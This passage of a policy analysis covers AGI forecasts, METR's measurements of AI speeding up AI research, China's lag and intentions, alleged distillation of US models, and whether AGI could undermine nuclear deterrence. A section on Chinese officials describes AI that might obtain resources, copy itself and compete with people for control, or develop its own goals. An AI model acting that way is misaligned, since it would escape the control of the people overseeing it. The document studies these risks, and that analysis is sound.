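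METR's test has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's January revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That was still too few for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks would be expensive because METR would have to pay skilled people to work on each one for days or weeks.

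The same model had an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, meaning that it succeeds four times out of five on tasks of that length. The median forecast among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was 3.4 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, so the model had almost reached their year-end figure before the survey closed.

Even a perfect measurement would not give a date for AGI, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out soon after the first study appeared. Someone has to decide what horizon is long enough, and the tasks leave out most of what people do at work. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80 per cent horizon he required for fully automated programming from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. At his doubling rate, that change alone brought his forecast date forward by about six months.

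### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project first forecasts an "automated coder", a system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. By August, the project gave most weight to a different trend, how much AI speeds up programmers.

The simplest version of this method subtracts one from the speed-up, so that zero means no benefit, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. Growing the remainder from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the same calculation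 would give 33 months.

Forecasts from time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they conceded that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they do not predict what would happen if governments intervened.

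### AI systems doing AI research

All these trends would accelerate if AI sped up AI research. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude did about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies assess their own progress, and staff can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

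Those tools are now old, and a later METR study found modest gains, but the warning about self-reports still applies. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

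Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Outsiders can examine the test scores, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. From these scores, METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4.

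The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, by treating part of the rise as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. So some acceleration is likely, but its size is uncertain, and the estimate of AI's share in it depends largely on METR's judgement of evidence that others cannot check. Scores on well-specified tasks are also weak evidence of performance on messier work.

In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up was below the factor of two at which its safety policy requires stronger precautions. In early November, it said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in a later filing that it had met the threshold, though partly because of what it expected from its next models.

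To double the overall pace of progress, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

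Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with a tenfold speed-up. However, the equal weighting is an assumption, and self-reports are unreliable. A reader who finds a tenfold speed-up implausible could use the same arithmetic to conclude that AI has contributed less than METR thinks.

The AI Futures team accepted METR's estimate and changed its forecasts within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of the acceleration they now infer below 4 per cent. They named METR's report as the biggest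 single reason for the change, so the uncertainty in METR's estimate also applies to their new dates.

### How far definitions explain the gap

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of AGI, and in July 2026 its forecasts for the two were four years apart. The stronger form requires, among other things, that the system assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay it even if the system could already do most office work.

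A Cybernews poll defined AGI much more loosely, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent of the 103 researchers polled thought AGI already existed. Investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody will be able to grade that prediction without a definition.

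| Forecast | Date | Respondents | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task done better and more cheaply than by workers | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Same survey | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in all non-physical jobs, with a cost limit | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
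| Metaculus, weaker version | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | Language, mathematics and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger version | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | Harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | October 2026 | 103 researchers | Matches a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks | 66% say it exists or will within five years |
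| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI Futures team | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Different definitions explain why some researchers think AGI already exists while others expect it in mid-century, but they don't explain the largest disagreement in the table. The AI Futures team sets a higher bar for ability than the Forecasting Research Institute and still expects AGI decades sooner. The institute's cost limit and its requirement that panellists agree might add a few years to its forecast, but hardly twenty. Its panel also answered six months before METR's report.

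The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens after AI can do AI research. If such systems could quickly learn every other kind of intellectual work, AI would meet even the strictest definition of AGI soon afterwards. But if law, medicine and management each require scarce data and slow trials in real workplaces, AGI could still be many years away even if AI research is automated in 2027.

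### Which policies could be ready in time

Some government measures take weeks or months. The US Commerce Department brought its October 2022 chip export rules into force within about two weeks of publishing them. Governments can write emergency plans or require reports from laboratories within months. Vetting an AI specialist for a top-secret clearance can take most of a year.

Treaties and large construction projects can take years. The United States and Russia agreed to negotiate New START, a nuclear arms treaty, in April 2009 and brought it into force 22 months later. They already had decades of practice counting the same kinds of weapons. Negotiators of a first AGI treaty would have no such experience. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took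 about a decade to build.

If AGI is two years away, a new chip plant cannot affect who builds it first, and a treaty that takes five years to negotiate cannot prevent it. Governments would have to rely on existing chips, people who already hold clearances, and quick agreements among a few companies or states. The plant might still be useful after AGI arrives, because a country needs chips to run it as well as to train it.

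If AGI is 25 years away, measures designed to work quickly become wasteful. A stockpile of AI chips would be obsolete long before anyone needed it, and a pause in training would give up years of useful products to avoid a distant danger. Chip plants, power stations, university programmes and research on how to verify a treaty would have time to produce results.

Few planners can commit to either date, and these forecasts do not require them to. Even the AI Futures team gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI as good as top experts will not arrive before 2028, so a five-year project could still be finished in time. In the later forecast, the one-in-five chance of arrival by 2039 is high enough to justify cheap preparation now, such as giving specialists security clearances and drafting emergency powers.

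Governments also lose time before they know they need to act. The acceleration at Anthropic seems to have begun in October 2025, and METR's assessment appeared 13 months later, so under a two-year forecast more than half the available time would already have passed. Anthropic had planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time it reached its threshold. When it announced that it had reached the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

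Forecasts also change faster than large projects can. Most of the individual forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A government that started or cancelled chip plants each time forecasts changed would not finish any. Governments would do better to judge such projects against the whole range of dates and to use the latest forecasts for measures that officials can adopt or reverse within months.

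## Evidence on how close China is and what it wants

A government that knew when AGI would arrive would still need to know how soon China could match an American system, and whether Chinese leaders were trying to build AGI first. Analysts can measure the gap between released American and Chinese models fairly well. But they have to infer intentions from plans, budgets and speeches, and the same evidence often fits opposite conclusions.

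### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, combines scores from many tests into a Capabilities Index. It uses the index to measure how long the best Chinese model took to reach a score that an American model already had. In January 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. American models held the top score throughout that period.

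Epoch also estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. This gap is different from the one between China and the United States, though people often confuse the two because most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. But Meta and OpenAI have released open models too, and Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3-Max. If an American company released a better open model, the open-closed gap would shrink, but Chinese developers' own models would be just as far behind. The open-closed gap matters more for how soon criminals and small states can run advanced AI on their own machines.

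Some estimates of China's lag are much smaller. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a fall in the performance gap from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues that no country should give up safety rules for a lead that disappears so quickly. The figures come from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which used ratings from a website where people compare two anonymous answers. On that site's scale, a two per cent difference means people prefer the better model about 54 times in 100. Many users ask everyday questions that both models answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on harder work.

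In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on software engineering and cyber tasks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the tasks than DeepSeek's best. The US government has a stake in the outcome, but the result is consistent with Epoch's finding that a gap remained.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, models from a country seven months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader's models can. If it doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed in April 2026, the same lag means they can complete tasks less than a third as long. All these comparisons also leave out systems that companies use internally but have not released.

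Recent opinion is consistent with a modest American lead. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) describes China as slightly behind at the cutting edge. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that the United States is still ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

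### Ways to close the gap

A rival will find it hardest to stop a country from catching up in AI through its own research. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is a "mixture of experts". It has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which greatly reduces the computing it needs. Export controls on chips limit the available computing, which makes such designs more valuable.

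Distillation can replace some of that research. A company sends a stronger model many questions and records the answers, along with the reasoning steps if it can get them, then trains its own model to produce similar text. It needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on, but not the stronger model's weights. It can copy only what the stronger model's developer lets customers use. If an American company kept its best system for internal research, Chinese firms would have only its older products to copy.

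Someone who stole a model's weights would get the whole model at once. A trillion weights take up a terabyte or two, which fits on a portable drive. The thief could run the model, remove its safeguards and train it further, but would not gain the staff's skills for building the next one. US officials have found evidence that entities linked to China are trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026). In the best-known criminal case, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing files on the company's AI chips and data-centre software, rather than model weights.

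All these routes require hardware, some of which reaches China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, often legally, or buy from Huawei. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the export controls, so he had a reason to choose a low figure.

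### The accusation against six Chinese firms

The most detailed official account of Chinese distillation so far is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. American companies restrict access from China, so the firms allegedly used grey-market resellers called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

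*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the charge a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". The six companies did not immediately comment. The accusation was politically useful because it came a few weeks before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, but American companies had been making similar complaints for some time. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude.

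Large-scale copying quite likely took place, but how much it contributed is far less clear. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these firms' development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a large number of requests shows only that a company tried hard to copy, and it may still have gained little. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so five billion copied tokens would equal about 0.03 per cent of that. Such a small share can still matter, because companies use copied answers late in training, when a little good material on reasoning or programming has a large effect. Measuring that effect would require training the same model without the copied material.

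The dates given by NSA, CISA and FBI also don't fit their list of American models that DeepSeek copied from. The agencies say the copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, to train V3 and the reasoning model R1. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1. DeepSeek has since updated V3, so the copying may have happened later than the agencies say. Still, the list is a poor guide to where particular Chinese abilities came from.

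The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip use by a rental price of two dollars an hour. Its technical report explained that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure would therefore understate the cost of catching up even if DeepSeek had copied nothing.

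American companies can make distillation less rewarding. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggestions, including limiting how much reasoning a model reveals and quietly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model. A company that used these measures too freely would give honest customers worse answers, and one that stopped selling its best model would lose the revenue that funds the next one. So distillation will probably remain possible as long as companies sell their frontier models.

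### What the export controls have done

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to fall just within the American export limits of October 2022 and could sell to China until Washington tightened the rules a year later. V3's success, which many people took as a sign that export controls had failed, is therefore evidence of a loophole in the 2022 rules. It is much weaker evidence about the stricter controls that followed, because companies could go on using chips they had already bought.

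There is better evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI development. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. In the same year, Epoch estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China about 15 per cent. The controls do not explain all of that gap, since American companies also spend far more on data centres.

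Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved without the controls. The evidence shows at most that the controls have reduced their compute but have not stopped them from staying within about a year of the leading developers. The shortage may matter more after a breakthrough than before it. If two countries had equally good models, the one with five times the compute could run five times as many of Mitre's AI programmers.

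In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. In January the Commerce Department issued rules limiting how many H200s could be sold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats this loosening as a sign that the US itself has not been racing consistently.

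According to Reuters, Chinese authorities first told customs officers to keep H200 chips out and only later approved some purchases. A government in an all-out race to AGI would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing's hesitation is more consistent with caring more about building its own chip industry, although it may also have been bargaining for better terms. The effect of the sales on Chinese models is hard to isolate because developers mix chips from several sources and often do not disclose which ones they used.

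### The case that China is racing

Several Chinese companies have named AGI as their goal. Liang has said since 2023 that it is DeepSeek's. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba among the firms aiming for superintelligence. The report it cites quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, only as saying that AGI is the company's main objective, but Wu told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was just a starting point and superintelligence the final aim.

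Chinese developers also talk openly about recursive self-improvement. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously and superintelligence much less so, though he expects this could change quickly. Wu's speech is an important exception, given Alibaba's size.

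Official writing also uses the language of rivalry. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article on AI in September 2026. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants China to use its system for mobilising resources nationwide. His proposals include more research on computing chips and AI development software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A national semiconductor investment fund that Beijing set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan, or about 47 billion dollars.

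US officials also cite the distillation campaigns. According to the Los Angeles Times, they argue that a country trying so hard to copy the best American models must ultimately want the same capabilities. This argument is reasonable but limited. A company that sells chatbots and programming tools would want a better model even if nobody in the Chinese government had ever thought about AGI, and the government could know about the copying without having ordered it.

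### The case that China puts adoption first

China's main AI policy, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, focuses on the use of AI in science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Cowhig describes it as a strategy for spreading AI through the whole of society. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but it sets no target date for AGI. Chen's article likewise calls for an "application-oriented approach", and he reported that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026.

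Chinese spending also looks modest for a race to the frontier. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Microsoft alone planned to spend about 80 billion dollars on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies cannot buy all the chips they want, so they may spend less than they would like. Investment in semiconductors fits either account of Chinese aims, because factories that use AI also need chips.

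Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. This point is stronger for China than for the United States, because China's leading laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models. A government that expected the next model to bring a decisive advantage would hardly let them do that. But publishing makes sense for a country that wants its systems used everywhere and lacks the chips to serve all those users itself.

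The evidence that the Chinese state prioritizes AI adoption is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is leading a race to AGI. There is also good evidence that some Chinese companies want AGI. The two findings are compatible, since American companies began their own race without a government plan.

### Chinese officials on AI escaping control

American analysts read Chinese warnings about advanced AI closely because a leadership that feared losing control of it might have less reason to race. The Los Angeles Times described Chen's article as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Communist Party control, and a US official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

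Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) lists the six risks in the article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security: threats to political security, more powerful cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, technological monopoly by other countries, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. AI that escapes human control is not one of them. Chen worries about people who use AI against China, such as foreign agents who spread political rumours with fake videos. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* (2026) reads him the same way and notes that he did not mention the American calls to slow down. His article is not evidence that Beijing wants to stop short of superintelligence.

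Other Chinese documents address loss of control. NDTV's *Explained* (2026) traces this concern to a safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The September 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi said AI should "always remain under human control".

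The strongest statement came in November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, knows of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers take the warning as the journal's own opinion, and the article did not call for slower development.

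A country that fears losing control of AI may still race to build it. Anthropic has warned of this danger for years while building some of the most capable models in the world, arguing that a careful company should be in front. Chinese officials could reason the same way. They also seem more confident than the Americans that AI can be controlled. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that they generally treat AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain.

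Experts disagree about what the warnings mean for diplomacy. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, especially while it thinks it is behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that China appears more willing to discuss an agreement because it is falling behind. Both could be right if Beijing wants to talk about accidents but refuses any limit on catching up. Its public position is close to this. According to The Straits Times, it has objected to measures that would restrict its ability to catch up.

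### Who gains from the story of a race

In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that the account of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating a threat that helps their business.

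AI companies benefit from talk of competition with China, which Abiri shows they use to argue against regulation. In comments on US policy in 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a material interest exaggerated a foreign threat. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is probably the best-known American example. The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, but by 1961 satellite photographs had revealed only a handful.

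Even some advocates of racing have been careful in describing what China was doing. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the picture could change "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised for AGI, a phrase that Amadori and colleagues quote. He expected this to happen, but many who repeated his argument treated it as though it already had.

One good reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a claim can be true even if a company has an interest in it, and the same holds for forecasts of AGI. Another is that the language of competition is not only Western. Chen uses it, and Abiri finds that people in both countries invoke the rivalry to resist regulation. But this second reply doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim that China is not racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. A minister who wants China to lead in AI technology could say everything Chen says without having that aim.

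Beijing also has a motive to shape how others see its AI policy. By stressing adoption, Chinese diplomats can blame the United States for the most dangerous advances in AI. When American company leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, CNA reported that a China Daily editorial dismissed the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Public statements from both governments therefore deserve some suspicion, and actions that require a government to give something up, such as turning away chips, are better evidence.

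The belief that a race is under way can also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if that belief takes hold. Chinese leaders read American speeches about winning AI and can see that export controls are meant to keep China behind. They could reasonably decide that it is too risky to assume American restraint, just as many American officials think it is too risky to assume Chinese restraint.

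### Why Beijing's intentions are hard to read

Much of the evidence on how close China is to artificial general intelligence, and what it wants, is secret. The Chinese military does not publish its AI budget, and a laboratory could begin a large training run for the state without telling anyone. Satellites settled the argument about Soviet missiles because missile bases are recognisable from above. But engineers can often switch a data centre from running models for hospitals to training new ones without any change that a satellite photograph would show.

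"China" also covers many institutions with different jobs. The Ministry of State Security looks for foreign threats, the Cyberspace Administration writes rules for online services, economic ministries want higher productivity, and companies such as Alibaba want customers. On 13 September 2026 Chen published his list of dangers, and the next day a foreign ministry spokesman accused Americans who had warned about AI of "fearmongering". Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* (2026) explains the contrast as Beijing wanting faster development and tighter control at once. That is plausible, but it means an analyst can find an official quotation to support almost any theory of Chinese policy.

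Even a correct reading of Beijing's AI policy might soon be out of date. In late 2022 Beijing defended its strict Covid policy for months and then abandoned most of it within weeks. An American breakthrough could change its AI policy just as abruptly, as Sullivan and Feldman expect. Beijing could not add many chips at short notice, but it could take over those that now serve consumers and assign its best researchers to a single project.

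Some early signs would be visible from outside. If several leading Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their model weights at about the same time, or if well-known researchers stopped attending foreign conferences, either would be more informative than another speech. If only one company stops publishing weights, that is weak evidence, because it may only want to charge for its models.

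## Theories of whether AGI would give one state a decisive advantage

If the best Chinese models stay about seven months behind American ones, the gap could decide the contest or hardly matter, depending on whether a state could turn a short lead in AGI into power that its rivals could not resist. A decisive advantage would let either the United States or China impose its will on the other, a slightly narrower test than Bostrom's world domination.

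### The argument and its premises

The argument for a decisive advantage has four steps, and each needs a premise that people dispute.

1. Automated research widens a small lead. Once the leader's AI systems do most AI research, its progress speeds up months before its rival's does. This requires that research labour is the main bottleneck, rather than chips, electricity or the time that experiments take.
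2. The lead becomes weapons and wealth. This requires factories, armed forces and companies to absorb new designs almost as fast as AI produces them.
3. Rivals cannot answer in time. This requires that they can neither copy the leader's systems quickly nor protect themselves by cheaper means, including nuclear weapons.
4. The advantage lasts. Amadori and colleagues describe a point beyond which the leader can keep or extend its lead indefinitely. This requires the leader to act on its advantage, or to keep growing faster, before progress levels off and others catch up.

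Aschenbrenner makes the military case for a decisive advantage in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers quickly making decades of progress in military technology. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the example is evidence only about conventional battles.

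### What a six-month lead is worth

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. At the normal pace of research, the leader is ahead by six months of progress. If AI makes research four times as fast, the six-month lead is equal to 24 months of normal progress. At ten times the normal pace, it is equal to 60 months.

The gap grows only until the rival's own systems reach the same speed as the leader's. In the tenfold case, the leader adds 60 months of progress in half a year while the rival adds six, so the gap widens from six months to 60. If progress later levels off, the rival reaches the plateau six months after the leader.

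Rendall and colleagues note that more than half the respondents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey saw at least an even chance of a tenfold speed-up within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twofold, which would make a six-month lead worth a year of research at normal speed. A country six months ahead would need research to run 40 to 60 times as fast as normal to match the 20-to-30-year lead that Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War.

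Developing a weapon also takes more than research. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, with four spent on research and design and six on testing, factories, procurement and training. Doing the research and design ten times as fast would cut the first four years to about five months. The other six years would not change, so the whole programme would take 6.4 years, which is only about 1.6 times as fast.

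| Pace of research | Lead in the laboratory | Lead in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 times normal | 24 months | 8.6 months |
| 10 times normal | 60 months | 9.4 months |

If AGI sped up only research, the leader would be just ten months ahead in the field, even if research took no time. If AGI also halved the time for testing, building and training, research at ten times the normal pace would put the leader almost 18 months ahead. The dispute is therefore largely about how much AGI can speed up work outside the laboratory. The political scientist James Fearon, in his essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the limits are severe, because a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs production lines, and an army that adopts it must make thousands of decisions on which its own departments disagree.

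Software avoids most of these delays. A tool that breaks into computer networks, or one that finds missile launchers in existing satellite photographs, needs no new factory. If AGI produces a sudden military advantage, that advantage will probably come from software of this kind.

### Why second-strike forces matter

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without winning a battle. Before these weapons existed, it usually had to defeat the enemy's army first. A nuclear state has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Russia and China put some of their missiles on trucks that move from place to place, Britain relies entirely on submarines, and the United States has submarines, bombers and missiles in underground silos.

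Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win despite having a weaker army. Even if AGI made the United States far richer than China, the United States might still be unable to dictate to China on matters that Chinese leaders consider vital.

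A state that wanted a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power would therefore have to remove the threat of retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) lists this among the conditions that even superintelligence would have to meet. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how high the bar is. A first strike becomes worthwhile only if the value of victory, V, reaches

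V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

Here p is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the loss from making the attempt itself. Ignoring I, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if victory is worth at least a ninth of the damage from retaliation. If retaliation would destroy most large cities, few victories would be worth that much. At 99 per cent the threshold falls to one ninety-ninth, which might tempt a reckless leader, but that leader would have to trust a probability that nobody could test.

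The same paper assumes that this restraint would not apply to AGI, because the first state to control it would dominate the others completely. Its model assumes that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence, so it cannot support that claim.

### How AI might find or disable nuclear forces

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of its opponent's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

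Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the sensors found. An attacker would have to locate every submarine at the same moment, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

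Missile trucks look more vulnerable, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at finding patterns in large collections of data. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might locate all of a rival's mobile launchers, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises the same concern about warheads and submarines. However, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that earlier studies greatly underestimate how hard the trucks are to track, because they assume the owners will operate them badly. The owners can hide trucks under netting, move them at night or under cloud, and build decoys.

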